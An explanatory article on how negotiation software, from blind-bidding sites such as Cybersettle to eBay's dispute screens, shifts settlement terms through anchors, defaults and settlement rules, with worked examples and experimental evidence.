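# How AI negotiation aids steer what humans agree to

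## How a suggestion, a default or a rule can change an agreement

A negotiation aid is software that helps people reach an agreement. It may advise one side, mediate between the sides, run the procedure through which they trade offers, or bargain on a person's behalf. In the 1990s websites began to offer blind bidding, in which software compares secret bids and settles the case if they meet or come close enough. This is a form of online dispute resolution (ODR), which means settling disputes through a website or app, with or without a human mediator. Newer aids run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can converse, advise and draft terms. Any of these aids can steer an agreement, which means changing its content, whether or not anybody intended the change and whether it leaves the parties better or worse off.

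### A dispute over a kitchen

A carpenter has fitted a kitchen and billed the client $6,000. The client thinks the work is poor and refuses to pay in full. If they go to court, the carpenter expects to end up with $2,800 after fees and lost working days, and the client expects to spend $4,400 in total. The carpenter should therefore accept any settlement above $2,800, and the client should accept any settlement below $4,400. These two figures are their reservation values. A reservation value is the worst deal a party would still accept. The bargaining range is the set of deals between these two values, which both people prefer to no deal.

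A party's surplus is what it gains from a deal compared with no deal. In this dispute the two surpluses always add up to $1,600, and the price only determines how the parties split that total.

| Settlement | Carpenter's surplus | Client's surplus |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $200 | $1,400 |
| $3,600 | $800 | $800 |
| $4,200 | $1,400 | $200 |

Each of the three settlements in the table is a Pareto improvement on going to court, meaning it makes at least one party better off and neither worse off. Neither party has a reason to refuse any of them, and neither knows the other's reservation value. An aid that moves the settlement from $3,000 to $4,200 shifts $1,200 from the client to the carpenter, but the client still signs willingly because paying $4,200 is better than going to court.

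The two can negotiate over more than price. Suppose they are about to settle at $3,600, and the client would also like the carpenter to rehang two crooked doors. The work is worth $500 to her and would take time he values at $150. If she pays $3,900 and he rehangs the doors, he is $150 better off than at $3,600 and she is $200 better off. This is a Pareto improvement on a deal both already found acceptable. People can easily miss it because neither knows what the work is worth to the other.

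### How an aid gets a grip on the outcome

If the two negotiate through a website, it might show a line beside the box for the client's first offer, stating that similar disputes settle for about $4,200. That number can act as an anchor, which pulls later judgements and offers towards it. Although nobody has proposed $4,200, the client may start thinking from there, offer $3,500 instead of $2,500, and end up paying more.

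A default is what happens, or what is preselected, if a party does nothing. It can change the terms of a deal. The settlement form might contain a ticked box that releases the carpenter from any further repairs, and if neither person unticks it, the carpenter doesn't have to fix the crooked doors. A default can also change what happens if they don't settle. If the site rules for the carpenter whenever the client fails to reply within ten days, doing nothing has a new consequence for her, and the most she would rationally pay to settle may change.

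The site could also propose specific terms, such as $3,900 with the doors included. A suggested offer is a figure or package that a party may accept, change or refuse. It can influence people's judgement as an anchor does, but it can also become the agreement with a click. It also shows both people the same terms without requiring either to concede first.

A settlement rule needs no hold on anyone's judgement at all. Say the carpenter secretly enters $3,200 as the least he will take and the client enters $4,000 as the most she will pay. Software that splits the difference settles the case at $3,600. Software that holds the client to her own bid settles it at $4,000, on exactly the same bids. (People who know the rule will bid with it in mind, so the rule can change the bids too.)

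Whom the aid works for matters a good deal. A one-sided aid serves one party, as when a chatbot advises the carpenter to open at $5,500. A neutral aid is meant to serve all parties equally, but its figures are not neutral in effect, because any other price in the range would have been better for one party and worse for the other. Even $3,600 looks even-handed only to someone who knows both reservation values. An agent that bargains for someone leaves that person less involved in the negotiation. A client with an adviser sees each offer and can refuse it, but a client who has told an agent to settle for anything under $4,400 may see only the result, with no later chance to correct for whatever influenced her when she set that limit.

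### Opening figures and final prices

All of these devices except the software are old, and much of the evidence on them comes from negotiations between people. Orr and Guthrie (2006), in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, pooled 19 results from 16 articles on simulated negotiations, nearly all of them face to face. The pooled correlation between the first figure in a negotiation and the outcome was 0.497, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. They calculated that it would take 113 unpublished studies with no effect to make the result statistically insignificant.

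A correlation between opening offers and final prices gives cents per dollar only if the two vary by similar amounts, so Orr and Guthrie are too generous when they read theirs as about fifty cents more in the final price for each extra dollar in the opening offer. One experiment in their set allows a direct calculation. William Bottom and Paul Paese had students negotiate over a used truck, and gave buyers a "tip" that the seller could get $15,000, $17,500 or $20,000 elsewhere. Every pair reached a deal. Buyers paid $18,110, $18,742 and $19,733 respectively, so adding $5,000 to the tip raised the price by $1,623, or about 32 cents per dollar. Because the tip did not come from the seller, it is closer than an opening offer to what an aid might display. But it was also relevant information, and a buyer who believed it had some reason to pay more.

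A number's relevance is not always so clear. Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie asked insurance professionals for the most they would pay to settle a claim over a car accident. None would pay the policy limit, but those told it was $150,000 gave a mean of $51,111, while those told it was $500,000 gave a mean of $79,352. The medians were closer, at $50,000 and $60,000. A second anchoring test on insurers by the same researchers found no significant effect.

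Knowledge seems to help somewhat. In Orr and Guthrie's data, the correlation was 0.54 when the opening figure was the only salient price and 0.38 when negotiators also knew something about the other side's position, though the margins of error overlap. Orr and Guthrie also report 0.37 for experienced negotiators, but this is hard to reconcile with their own coding, in which the two studies of experienced people show correlations of 0.39 and 0.78. Relying on expertise for protection would be unwise.

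The best estimate for opening offers now comes from a much larger synthesis, *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025), which combined 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. The correlation between first offer and agreed value was 0.62. When experimenters set the opening offer, so a better product could not explain both a high opening and a high price, ambitious openings produced better outcomes than moderate ones by 1.14 standard deviations. But they also led to more failed negotiations and left the other side less satisfied, by about 0.4 standard deviations in each case.

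Some of this probably reflects journals' tendency to publish positive results. Petrowsky and colleagues applied seven checks for it. The supposed advantage of merely going first, 0.42 standard deviations before correction, fell to around zero under three of them. The advantage of opening ambitiously shrank to 0.56 or 0.32 under two methods, and only the smaller estimate was still statistically distinguishable from zero; it needed no correction under other methods. Two preregistered experiments with 2,121 people make the effect credible despite this. In the first, buyers faced a scripted seller who asked between $21 million and $36 million for a factory. Higher demands drew higher counteroffers, but also made buyers angrier and more likely to expect failure. In the second, where buyers and sellers negotiated several issues in the sale of a café, the effect on final counteroffers was about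 a quarter weaker.

Researchers have not fully settled why anchors work. One account is that people adjust away from the number but stop too soon. Another is that considering a number brings to mind facts that fit it, so a high price makes a buyer think of the factory's merits. When Petrowsky and colleagues asked their buyers about both, higher demands led them to report thinking less about the merits and adjusting more adequately, the opposite of what the accounts predict. Perhaps people cannot observe these processes in themselves. If so, asking users whether a displayed figure influenced them will not reveal much.

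This synthesis excluded third-party estimates, such as those a negotiation aid gives. General research on anchoring partly fills the gap. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the difference between high and low anchors at 0.825 standard deviations and finds it still large after correction for publication bias. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchors were random numbers or when people had incentives. People reading a figure on a dispute website don't see it as random, but they do have money at stake, which may weaken the effect.

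A high opening isn't always the better tactic, either. According to *When your anchor sinks your boat*, when one party has perfect background information and the other has none, each does better if the other makes the first offer. A carpenter who guesses badly and opens at $3,000 gives up most of the bargaining range.

### Terms that win by standing still

Defaults influence agreements in a different way, one that economists long doubted. They reasoned that if two parties can cheaply write any term they like into a contract, the term the law supplies when they write none should not affect what they want. *The Status Quo Bias and Contract Default Rules* (Korobkin, 1998) tested this on 151 law students, who advised a fictional courier on its contract with a mail-order company. One question was whether the courier should be liable for all losses from a late parcel or only for foreseeable ones.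 The courier's accountants estimated the difference at $0 to $10 per parcel.

Students who learned that limited liability was the default wanted at least $6.96 per parcel to give it up. Students who learned that full liability was the default would pay at most $4.46 per parcel for limited liability. Korobkin then paired the answers as if lawyers with these valuations were negotiating with each other. The parties would have replaced the default in just under 30% of 1,456 pairings, compared with an expected 50% if the default had no influence. Students valued a second term, which excused the courier when delivery became impossible, at an average of $302,000 when it was the default and $78,000 when it was not.

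Defaults could reverse which term most students favoured. When the legal default was for each side to pay its own legal fees, 41% of the students preferred that the loser pay, compared with 72% when "loser pays" was the default. Those groups had only 17 and 18 members, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Whether a term is the law's default turns out to matter less than whether it is the starting point for negotiation. In a follow-up, Korobkin (1998), in *Inertia and Preference in Contract Negotiation*, told students that the parties had started from a trade association's form contract, and that the law's default was the opposite of the form's term. The students now favoured the form. They wanted $7.24 to give up limited liability when the form included it, but would pay only $4.08 to remove full liability when the form included that instead. Korobkin attributes this to inertia,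 arguing that people expect to regret a bad outcome more if they acted to bring it about, so they lean towards whatever will hold if they do nothing. When software drafts an agreement, the terms it chooses likewise become the starting point.

The finding has limits. The students were unpaid, gave advice on paper and never met an opponent. An earlier experiment by Stewart Schwab, in which teams did negotiate, found almost no effect. A disputed clause appeared in 57.4% of contracts under one default and 51.9% under the other. But Schwab's negotiators knew exactly how many points each term was worth, and Korobkin found that the preference for inaction disappears when the consequences are certain. If so, a preset price should be easier to change than a preset liability clause whose cost nobody can foresee.

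An experiment with real incentives also supports Korobkin. In *Testing the Endowment Effect for Default Rules*, Marcin and Nicklisch (2024) had people bargain in a laboratory over lotteries and safe payoffs, with a default that determined who held the right to the safe option. People demanded more to give up the right than they would pay to get it, even under a pricing procedure designed to make stating their true valuation the best strategy. The gap narrowed as the lottery and the safe option grew further apart in expected value, which suggests that a default has the most influence when the options are close in expected value.

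### The same terms from a different source

People judge a suggested offer partly by who wrote it. Ross (1995), in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, describes the tendency to mark down a proposal because it comes from an adversary. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal*, used a real Israeli government peace plan and varied only its stated source. Israeli Jews rated the plan lower when they believed it was Palestinian. In a second study, they found the same pattern among both Jewish and Arab Israelis for a Palestinian plan. Distrust of the particular author seems to matter as well as nationality, since Jewish "hawks", but not "doves", saw a proposal attributed to a dovish Israeli government as bad for their own people.

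How a deal is presented can have a similar effect after the bargaining is over. *Concessions for concessions sake* describes an experiment with Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. Their approval of the same deal depended strongly on whether the text framed it as a defeat for the Israeli or the Palestinian side.

*Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) reasonably argues that this need not all be prejudice, because an opponent's support for a proposal is evidence about its value when that value is uncertain. If the carpenter cheerfully offers to settle for $3,600, the client may reasonably suspect that his case is weaker than she had thought.

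Either way, a neutral aid could reduce the discount. When a website proposes $3,600, the client learns nothing from the proposal about whether the carpenter likes it, and so has one less reason to mark it down. The experiment with the Israeli plan doesn't show how much of the discount this removes, because it compared only one's own side with the opponent and included no neutral author. The benefit presumably also depends on people continuing to believe that the aid is neutral.

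### Why steering is not the same as harm

Suppose the carpenter demands $5,500, the client offers $2,000, and both are angry enough to go to court. The site proposes $3,600 and they accept. The site has determined the entire agreement, and each person is $800 better off than they would have been in court. If the site had instead pointed out the doors, it would have steered them from a good deal to one they both preferred. In either case, the site could not have helped them without influencing what they agreed to.

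An opening figure can make a deal more likely as well as shift its terms. In an experiment that Orr and Guthrie recount, Russell Korobkin and Chris Guthrie presented students with a final settlement offer of $12,000 for a defective car. Students were more likely to accept if the first offer had been $2,000 than if it had been $10,000, because the low opening offer had lowered their expectations. Whether this helped them depends on what they would have got by refusing.

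Whether a settlement harms the client depends on what it is compared with. Settling at $4,200 saves her $200 compared with going to court, but costs her $600 more than the $3,600 settlement she might have reached without the site. Both comparisons are accurate, but an operator who quotes only the first omits what the client would most like to know. Defaults raise the same problem, but the loss is harder to see because it may be a better term that nobody asked for.

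An aid does the clearest harm when it misleads someone about the alternative to a deal. If the site's figures persuade the client that a court would make her pay $5,500, she may settle for $4,800, which is $400 more than her original, accurate estimate of what court would cost. That deal is outside the bargaining range, although it looks good to her. A misled party may also have legal grounds to challenge the agreement, for instance if the influence undermined free and informed consent. But accurate figures about court would steer her too. Orr and Guthrie recommend that negotiators defend themselves against anchors by looking at statistics from similar cases, which a website could easily supply.

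## Blind bidding: how the settlement rule changes the bids

A blind-bidding site can steer a settlement without showing the parties any figures. The size of the effect depends on the site's settlement rule and on how people change their bids once they know that rule.

### Three offers against three demands

Cybersettle, a New York company, ran the original blind-bidding service, mostly for insurers, claims administrators and lawyers. In the procedure described by the law firm Pinsent Masons, a claims handler enters three secret offers, each the most the insurer will pay in one round. The claimant's lawyer then enters three secret demands, each the least the client will accept in that round. The software compares each round's offer and demand in order. If the offer exceeds the demand in any round, the case settles at the midpoint.

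In the company's patent, *Computerized dispute resolution system and method*, Burchetta and Brofman give the example of an insurer that offers $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000 in successive rounds. Suppose the claimant would accept $55,000. If she demands that amount in every round, the case settles in the second round at $57,500. If she demands $90,000, then $70,000, then $55,000, it settles in the third round at $67,500. She gains $10,000 by holding back, provided the insurer's offers keep rising, and the insurer has a similar reason to start low. Burchetta and Brofman point out that the other side never learns of a failed demand, so claimants can be realistic without looking weak. But this secrecy also lets claimants make inflated demands in the first two rounds without antagonizing the insurer.

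Under one rule in the patent, bids that cross settle at the claimant's demand instead of the midpoint, so an offer of $80,000 and a demand of $55,000 produce a settlement of $55,000 rather than $67,500. Another rule settles the case at the midpoint even if the offer falls short of the demand, as long as the gap is no more than 30% of the demand or $5,000, whichever is greater. An insurer that offers $70,000 under this rule has to pay $85,000 if the demand is $100,000. A built-in calculator warns the insurer that it may have to pay more than it offered. The parties agree on the rule beforehand, and the result binds them.

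### What New York City reported

Most figures on Cybersettle's success come from the company or its customers. In early 2004 its president, Charles Brofman, claimed 83,000 transactions and more than half a billion dollars in settlements in a statement printed by Insurance Journal (2004). The company also thought that a $12.5 million product-liability settlement could be the largest reached through any web application. According to Pinsent Masons, the first set of bids in that case failed, and the parties settled on their third attempt, less than 24 hours after they began. Because the parties could resubmit, the limit of three rounds constrained them less than it appeared to.

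About 24,000 people a year file claims against New York City, over matters such as sidewalks, schools and city vehicles. Government Technology reported that the comptroller's office planned to enter about 9,000 of these claims into Cybersettle shortly after filing. The city reported that it settled 998 claims through Cybersettle between February 2004 and June 2005. These settlements averaged $11,252 and came an average of 278 days after filing. The city's other settlements in that period averaged $38,809 and took an average of 1,629 days.

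The city claimed that the project had cut the average settlement cost of its three largest claim types by $27,241, but the comparison can't show that. PropertyCasualty360's *New York City Settling Claims Via The Web* (2004) explained that the city planned to use the site for relatively small, easily settled claims so that its staff could concentrate on complex ones. The waiting times aren't comparable either. A claim filed and settled during the trial could take at most about 500 days, while the other group clearly included cases that had waited for years. The city could have obtained much the same averages even if Cybersettle had no effect on what anyone agreed to.

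One lawyer's account suggests that in some cases the settlement rule had no effect on the amount. In the Indisputably blog post *Cybersettle and the Value of Online Dispute Resolution*, a lawyer who often sued the city explained that he and the city's claims adjuster would negotiate a figure themselves and then enter it into Cybersettle, which returned the same figure. The adjuster could then point to the program if anybody questioned the settlement. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that a settlement rule can influence whether an official dares to sign even when it doesn't affect the price. The lawyer also said he now took on smaller claims than before because they settled faster.

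In *First Draft Paper on ODR Case Studies* (July 2014), written for an advisory group of England's Civil Justice Council, Graham Ross noted that Cybersettle's website no longer appeared to offer the service. The service continued through a partnership with the International Centre for Dispute Resolution, for disputes between businesses and their suppliers.

### Why honest bids don't pay

In the kitchen dispute, the carpenter would accept $2,800 and the client would pay $4,400. If both enter these figures, a midpoint rule settles the case at $3,600. If the client enters $3,400 instead, the price falls to $3,100 and she saves $500. But if the carpenter also exaggerates and enters $3,600, they go to court even though both would prefer a settlement.

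Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson published the standard model of this problem in 1983. A buyer and a seller each submit one sealed bid, knowing their own reservation value but only the range of values the other might have. They trade if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's. The price is k times the buyer's bid plus (1 − k) times the seller's, where k is a number between 0 and 1 that both sides know in advance. Cybersettle's midpoint rule corresponds to k = ½. With k = 0, the seller's bid is the price.

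Suppose k = ½ and each reservation value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A buyer who lowers a bid by one point saves half a point if the trade still happens, but loses the trade if the seller's bid falls within that point. The seller faces the same choice in reverse. The saving and the risk balance for both sides when the buyer bids two-thirds of their value plus 8.3 and the seller asks two-thirds of theirs plus 25. These strategies form one of the game's several equilibria, meaning neither side can do better by changing strategy alone. A buyer who values the item at 60 then bids 48.3 and a seller who values it at 40 asks 51.7, so they miss a deal worth 20 points to them jointly.

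In this equilibrium, people trade only if their joint surplus is at least 25 points. In *Experimental investigation of ODR systems*, Hakimov, Kesten and Özyurt (2023) calculate the effect on an equivalent dispute over 100 items. Half of all pairs have no possible deal, 28% have enough surplus to settle, and the remaining 22% would both gain from a deal but can't reach one. Better software can't simply remove this loss, because for disputes over one issue, even the best rule neither secures every worthwhile deal nor makes honest bidding the best strategy. *Efficiency of Online Dispute Resolution*, an economic analysis of Cybersettle, also concludes that the platform's settlement system creates "crucial inefficiencies".

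### A rule that rewards early concessions

Smartsettle ONE, a product of the Canadian company iCan Systems, tries to stop people from holding back by changing how the software divides an overlap. Thiessen and Holt (2017), in *Resolving Insurance Claims with Smartsettle ONE*, who are executives of the company, describe a bidding process in sessions. Each side makes a visible bid and can also make a more generous secret one. When the secret bids overlap, the software favours whoever moved least in the last session:

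Settlement = (claimant's last move × claimant's final bid + insurer's last move × insurer's final bid) ÷ (sum of the two moves)

In one example, the claimant's secret bid falls $7,000, from $55,000 to $48,000, and the insurer's rises $14,000, from $40,000 to $54,000. Because the insurer moved twice as far, its final bid gets twice the weight, and the case settles at $52,000 instead of the $51,000 midpoint. The claimant gets the extra $1,000 for making a reasonable bid sooner.

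The formula can reward early concessions much more heavily. If the claimant had gone to $48,000 in the first session and stayed there, her last move would have been zero and she would have received the insurer's full $54,000. But if the insurer had bid generously in that session too, the case would have settled then, and her large move would have counted against her. She could be sure of the reward only if she knew when the insurer would concede.

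Thiessen and Holt offer no data on whether the rule makes people concede earlier. They tell insurers that they have an opportunity to settle claims "at amounts lower than what was historically experienced" and can automate their moves entirely. The formula treats both sides alike, but an insurer that uses it every week will probably learn to exploit it better than someone with a single disability claim.

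### A margin for near misses

A margin looks like an obvious way to rescue deals that exaggeration would otherwise prevent. If two bids come close, the site treats them as a match and splits the difference. Gabuthy and Marchand (2004), in *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?*, modelled a site that works as follows:

- If the defendant's offer is at least as high as the plaintiff's demand, the defendant pays the demand.
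- If the demand is higher than the offer, but by no more than 30% of the offer, the defendant pays the midpoint.
- If the demand is higher still, there is no settlement and neither side gets anything.

Gabuthy and Marchand wrote that most providers used a margin of 30%. The journal version of their paper, *Does resorting to online dispute resolution promote agreements?* (Gabuthy, Jacquemet and Marchand, 2008), omits this statement and gives 5% and 20% as examples of margins that providers set.

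Without a margin, the defendant's offer affects whether there is a deal but not the price. Offering less than the full reservation value, v, therefore saves nothing and may lose a worthwhile settlement, so the defendant should offer v. The plaintiff's demand becomes the price if there is a deal. A demand of b then gains the plaintiff b − v, where v is now the plaintiff's own reservation value. When values can go up to 100, the chance of a deal is proportional to 100 − b. The plaintiff's expected gain is therefore proportional to (b − v)(100 − b), which is largest when b is halfway between v and 100, so the plaintiff should demand 0.5v + 50.

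With a 30% margin, the defendant's offer starts to affect the price, because a lower offer lowers the midpoint in every near miss. The defendant also has less to fear from bidding low, since the margin will often rescue the deal. The model now predicts an offer of 0.79v. The plaintiff's problem hardly changes, and the predicted demand is 0.49v + 50.49. Here is what happens when the defendant's reservation value is 80 and the plaintiff's is 40:

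| | No margin | 30% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant's offer | 80 | 63.2 |
| Plaintiff's demand | 70 | 70.1 |
| Settlement | 70 | 66.7 |
| Defendant's surplus | 10 | 13.3 |
| Plaintiff's surplus | 30 | 26.7 |

The plaintiff and defendant would have settled without the margin. The margin moves 3.3 points from the plaintiff to the defendant, although nobody suggested a figure and neither person misunderstood anything. Someone who saw only the final bids might even think the margin saved the deal, because those bids no longer cross without it.

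The margin does little for its intended purpose. A plaintiff with a reservation value of 40 settles with any defendant whose value is at least 70 without the margin, or about 68 with it. The site becomes more lenient, but lower offers offset almost all of that leniency. Arbitration has a similar problem, called the chilling effect, in which people who expect an arbitrator to split the difference have less reason to move towards each other beforehand. This is a problem for the profession's case for blind bidding, whose promoters argued that it would encourage "natural" agreements by letting the parties negotiate without a third party. *Online Dispute Resolution and Bargaining*, Gabuthy's earlier theory paper, examines that case.

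### What people did in the laboratory

Providers keep their cases confidential, so Gabuthy and Marchand tested the model on 160 students in Lyon. Each student played either the buyer (the defendant) or the seller (the plaintiff) for all 40 rounds and changed partners every round. They received new private values each round and earned two euros per 100 points. Some sessions had no margin and others had a margin of 30%. In the low-conflict sessions, defendants' values ran from 40 to 100 and plaintiffs' from 0 to 60, so a deal that both preferred to no deal existed about 94% of the time. In the high-conflict sessions, the ranges were 20 to 100 and 0 to 80, and such a deal existed about 72% of the time.

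Without a margin, defendants offered 5% or 6% less than their reservation values, close to the honest bidding that the model predicts. With the margin, they offered 27% less under low conflict and 14% less under high conflict. After the researchers adjusted for differences in values and for learning in the first ten rounds, the margin lowered offers by about 15 points under low conflict and 6 under high conflict. Plaintiffs' demands did not change significantly.

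The bids met in 65.4% of pairings when there was no margin, but in only 39.1% when there was one. Settling the near misses that fell within the margin brought the overall settlement rate back up to 63.5%. The margin therefore settled about 24 near misses per 100 pairings, but bidding had changed so much that about 26 fewer pairings reached a deal without it.

The totals conceal a difference between the two levels of conflict. The predicted rates in this table follow from the model's bids and the ranges of values, and the earnings are average points per round:

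| Conflict and margin | Predicted settlements | Actual settlements | Plaintiff's earnings | Defendant's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, none | 58% | 76.5% | 15.65 | 21.96 |
| Low, 30% | 61% | 69.25% | 13.71 | 18.98 |
| High, none | 38% | 54.25% | 7.50 | 14.58 |
| High, 30% | 40% | 57.75% | 9.95 | 12.13 |

Under low conflict, the margin reduced settlements by about seven percentage points, and both sides earned less. Under high conflict, settlements rose by 3.5 points. Gabuthy and colleagues suggest that defendants bid less aggressively there because failure was a more credible threat. In *Dossier "Economie Expérimentale"*, which reprints the journal version, Boun My, Igersheim and Massoni (2022) summarise the experiment as showing more frequent agreement when disagreement is high, which overstates the result. The regression shows that the margin's effect differed between the two levels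 of conflict, but not that the margin increased settlements under high conflict. Chance could easily produce a difference of 3.5 points even if all 1,600 high-conflict pairings were independent. They weren't, because the matching gave only four separate groups of students for each combination of margin and conflict.

People also settled much more often than the model predicts, mainly because plaintiffs demanded less. Without a margin, their demands were about a quarter lower than predicted. Defendants earned more than plaintiffs in every condition, although the predicted bids would have earned plaintiffs twice as much as defendants, because the plaintiff's demand sets the price.

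In the worked example, a margin moves money towards defendants, but under high conflict the experiment showed the opposite shift. The average pair earned 22.08 points with or without the margin, but with it, 2.45 of those points went to the plaintiff instead of the defendant. With 20 people in each role per condition, this shift could be partly or wholly chance, but it is still a reason not to use the model to predict who will benefit. The experiment gives convincing evidence that defendants respond to the rule, but much weaker evidence about who ends up better off.

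The experiment also differed from a real site in several ways. The students bid once per dispute, while Cybersettle allowed three rounds and resubmission. If the students failed to agree, they earned nothing and could not go to court. The benchmark, in which defendants bid almost honestly, depends on the demand becoming the price when bids cross. Under the midpoint rule that Pinsent Masons describes, both sides already have a reason to exaggerate, so adding a margin might change their bids less.

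### Software that corrects for exaggeration

A newer approach lets people exaggerate and has the software correct for it. Rustamdjan Hakimov and three co-investigators registered an online trial of this idea in June 2026 (*Online Dispute Resolution*). Pairs of participants divide 100 points, worth two pence each. Each participant has a private fallback, drawn at random between 0 and 100 points, which they receive if the pair doesn't agree. This fallback is their reservation value, so a deal can benefit both only if the two fallbacks add up to less than 100.

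The plan assigns 800 people to each of four procedures. In the first, they bargain directly. In the second, each person submits one request. If the two requests add up to 100 points or less, the software recommends giving each person their request plus half of what is left. For example, requests of 50 and 30 leave 20 points, so it recommends 60 and 40. If the requests add up to more than 100, it recommends no deal. The third procedure gives people one chance to revise requests that exceed the limit.

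The fourth procedure uses an algorithm when the two requests add up to more than is available. The researchers use the second group's data to estimate how a person's request relates to their fallback. The software then predicts each person's fallback from their request and recommends giving them that amount plus half of what remains. Suppose two people request 70 and 50 when only 100 points are available. If the software predicts fallbacks of 45 and 25, 30 points remain, so it recommends 60 and 40. Both people can accept or reject the recommendation, whereas the parties using Cybersettle had agreed to be bound before they knew the price.

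The correction does not make honesty the best strategy. A higher request leads the software to predict a higher fallback, and every extra point of predicted fallback adds half a point to the recommended share. If people exaggerated more in response, the software would overestimate their fallbacks and recommend too few deals.

There is little sign of this so far. In a July 2026 update, Hakimov reported that requests under the algorithm did not differ significantly from those under the one-shot procedure. The trial is large enough to detect differences in requests as small as about 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations, so a reaction as large as the one in Lyon is unlikely. But the students in Lyon had 40 rounds to learn and were still changing their bids during the first ten, while Hakimov's participants have only four rounds. An insurer with thousands of claims would have far more practice than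 either group.

Because the requests were so similar, the researchers dropped a plan to re-estimate the algorithm from the fourth group's own requests. The AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists record the designs of their experiments, shows that they added a group of 600 people instead. For this group, the software lowers each request by one and a half times the exaggeration it predicts. Suppose two people request 90 and 70, and the software predicts fallbacks of 65 and 45. The original algorithm would recommend no deal, because these fallbacks add up to 110. The stronger version lowers the requests to 52.5 and 32.5, and recommends 60 and 40. If the predictions are right, both people should refuse, because their fallbacks are better. But if the true fallbacks are 50 and 30, both gain from a deal that the original algorithm would not have recommended. Participants see the same instructions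 and screens as under the original algorithm, so they cannot tell that the software is discounting their requests more heavily.

The researchers have posted no results on agreement or earnings. Once they do, the trial can show whether, when a deal is possible, a chance to revise bids or an algorithm's recommendation leads to more agreements and higher earnings than a single round of bidding. It can detect differences of about 7.5 to 9 percentage points in the failure rate, so it could miss a change as small as the 3.5 points in Lyon's high-conflict sessions. It is less suited to showing what happens when people understand the algorithm, because none of the listed groups differs only in how much participants know about the rule, although the trial's full title mentions "mechanism transparency".

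The earlier experiment by Hakimov and colleagues tests another remedy, adding a second issue. Under certain conditions, a rule for two issues can secure every worthwhile deal and make honesty the best strategy, which no rule can do for a single sum of money. The carpenter and the client might be easier to help if the site covered the crooked doors as well as the price. The experiment also has no posted results. A third trial, AEA RCT Registry's *An experiment on algorithmic mediation* (2026), compares an algorithmic mediator with free bargaining among 480 people, and tests whether knowing the other person's gender changes what people demand. It runs until March 2027.

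## eBay-style dispute flows: menus, deadlines and what happens by default

Blind bidding only works if both people are willing to name a figure. Most disputes on online marketplaces start with something more basic, such as a buyer who wants help with a parcel that hasn't arrived. eBay handles these disputes through a fixed series of screens, and on each one the buyer or seller picks from a short list of problems, remedies or replies, usually before a deadline. These lists and deadlines can steer the outcome even if nobody suggests a price.

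### From SquareTrade to the resolution centres

In 1999 Ethan Katsh, a professor at the University of Massachusetts, started a pilot project to resolve disputes between eBay buyers and sellers. According to Rule's *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (2017), the pilot grew into SquareTrade, a start-up whose mediators resolved several million disputes over the public ratings that eBay users gave each other.

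SquareTrade handled disputes in two stages. *Virtual Justice* (Ambrogi, 2004), written by one of the company's mediators, explains that the two sides first exchanged messages on a private case page, where the software also suggested possible resolutions. This stage was free. If it failed, either side could ask for a mediator, which cost $20 for an eBay case according to SquareTrade's *Working with eBay*. Few people would pay that over a $40 purchase, so the software's suggestions were probably the only outside proposals that many people in small disputes saw.

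*Integrated Electronic Marketplace and Online Dispute Resolution System* (Vaidyanathan, Quinn and colleagues, 2009), a SquareTrade patent first filed in 2000, describes software that searches past cases and shows both sides the likely outcomes with their probabilities. If a buyer wants $40 back and the seller offers $34, the figures are within 20% of each other, so the software gives both the option of settling at the midpoint, $37. If someone misses the deadline for making an offer, the software enters a default value as that person's offer. Someone who ignores the case altogether gets reminders and then loses. A patent is only a design, and eBay's customers may never have used all of these features.

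SquareTrade did sell one service, the *Expedited Resolution Service*, that relied on silence in a similar way. It monitored a seller's ratings and automatically filed a case to have any negative one withdrawn, unless the seller cancelled by the next day. The case could proceed if the reviewer agreed to mediate or failed to reply within 14 days, even if they had never opened the email.

eBay brought dispute resolution in-house in 2003 and hired Colin Rule to run it. His team built the Dispute Console, which later became the Resolution Center, and worked with PayPal, the payment company that eBay had bought in 2002. Rule describes the design as a staircase. The person complaining first identifies the problem, then the two sides negotiate with the software's help, and if that fails, eBay or PayPal decides. Either side can move the case up a step without the other's consent. Rule thought this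 necessary because a seller who already has the money may prefer never to reach an agreement.

Rule left in 2011 and took the approach to Modria, a company he co-founded to provide dispute software to other organisations. Blanchard (2016), in *Yale Law School's Seminar in Private Law*, recounts that by 2016 Rule was presenting a Dutch platform for divorcing couples as a prototype for the future of justice. The choices in a menu for shopping disputes therefore matter for other kinds of dispute too.

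### A missing $40 lamp

Suppose a buyer pays $40, postage included, for a lamp that never arrives. eBay's help pages from 2026 describe what happens next. Details vary by country. The buyer's screens described here are from the British site, and the seller's are from the Australian and Canadian sites.

eBay's *Get help with an item that hasn't arrived* gives the buyer up to 30 days after the estimated delivery date to report the problem. She selects "I didn't receive it" and ticks either "I'd like a refund" or "I'd still like the item". She can add information in her own words, but there is no box for a partial refund, or for a discount if the lamp comes too late to be a birthday present. To get either, she has to think of it, write it out and persuade the seller.

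She also can't recover more than she paid. *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014) gives the example of a phone whose faulty battery starts a fire. eBay's process can refund the price of the phone, but the buyer would have to go elsewhere, such as to court, to seek compensation for the burns and the damaged house.

Choosing the right category matters too. If the lamp turns up broken, the buyer has to close her report, which she can't reopen, and start a return request instead. A wrong choice once had much worse consequences on PayPal. Around 2005, O'Reilly's *File a Dispute* warned readers never to select "Item Not as Described". PayPal's protection then covered only missing items, so anyone who chose that option lost the case immediately and couldn't try again.

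In Rule's original design, a buyer filing a dispute picked her reasons from detailed forms, with no open text box, and the software wrote her first message from those choices. The seller, who had ratings to protect, got the first chance to write freely. Rule did this because eBay's data showed that a hostile first message usually led to a hostile exchange. The design probably kept many disputes civil, but it also meant that only the seller could start by explaining the problem in their own words.

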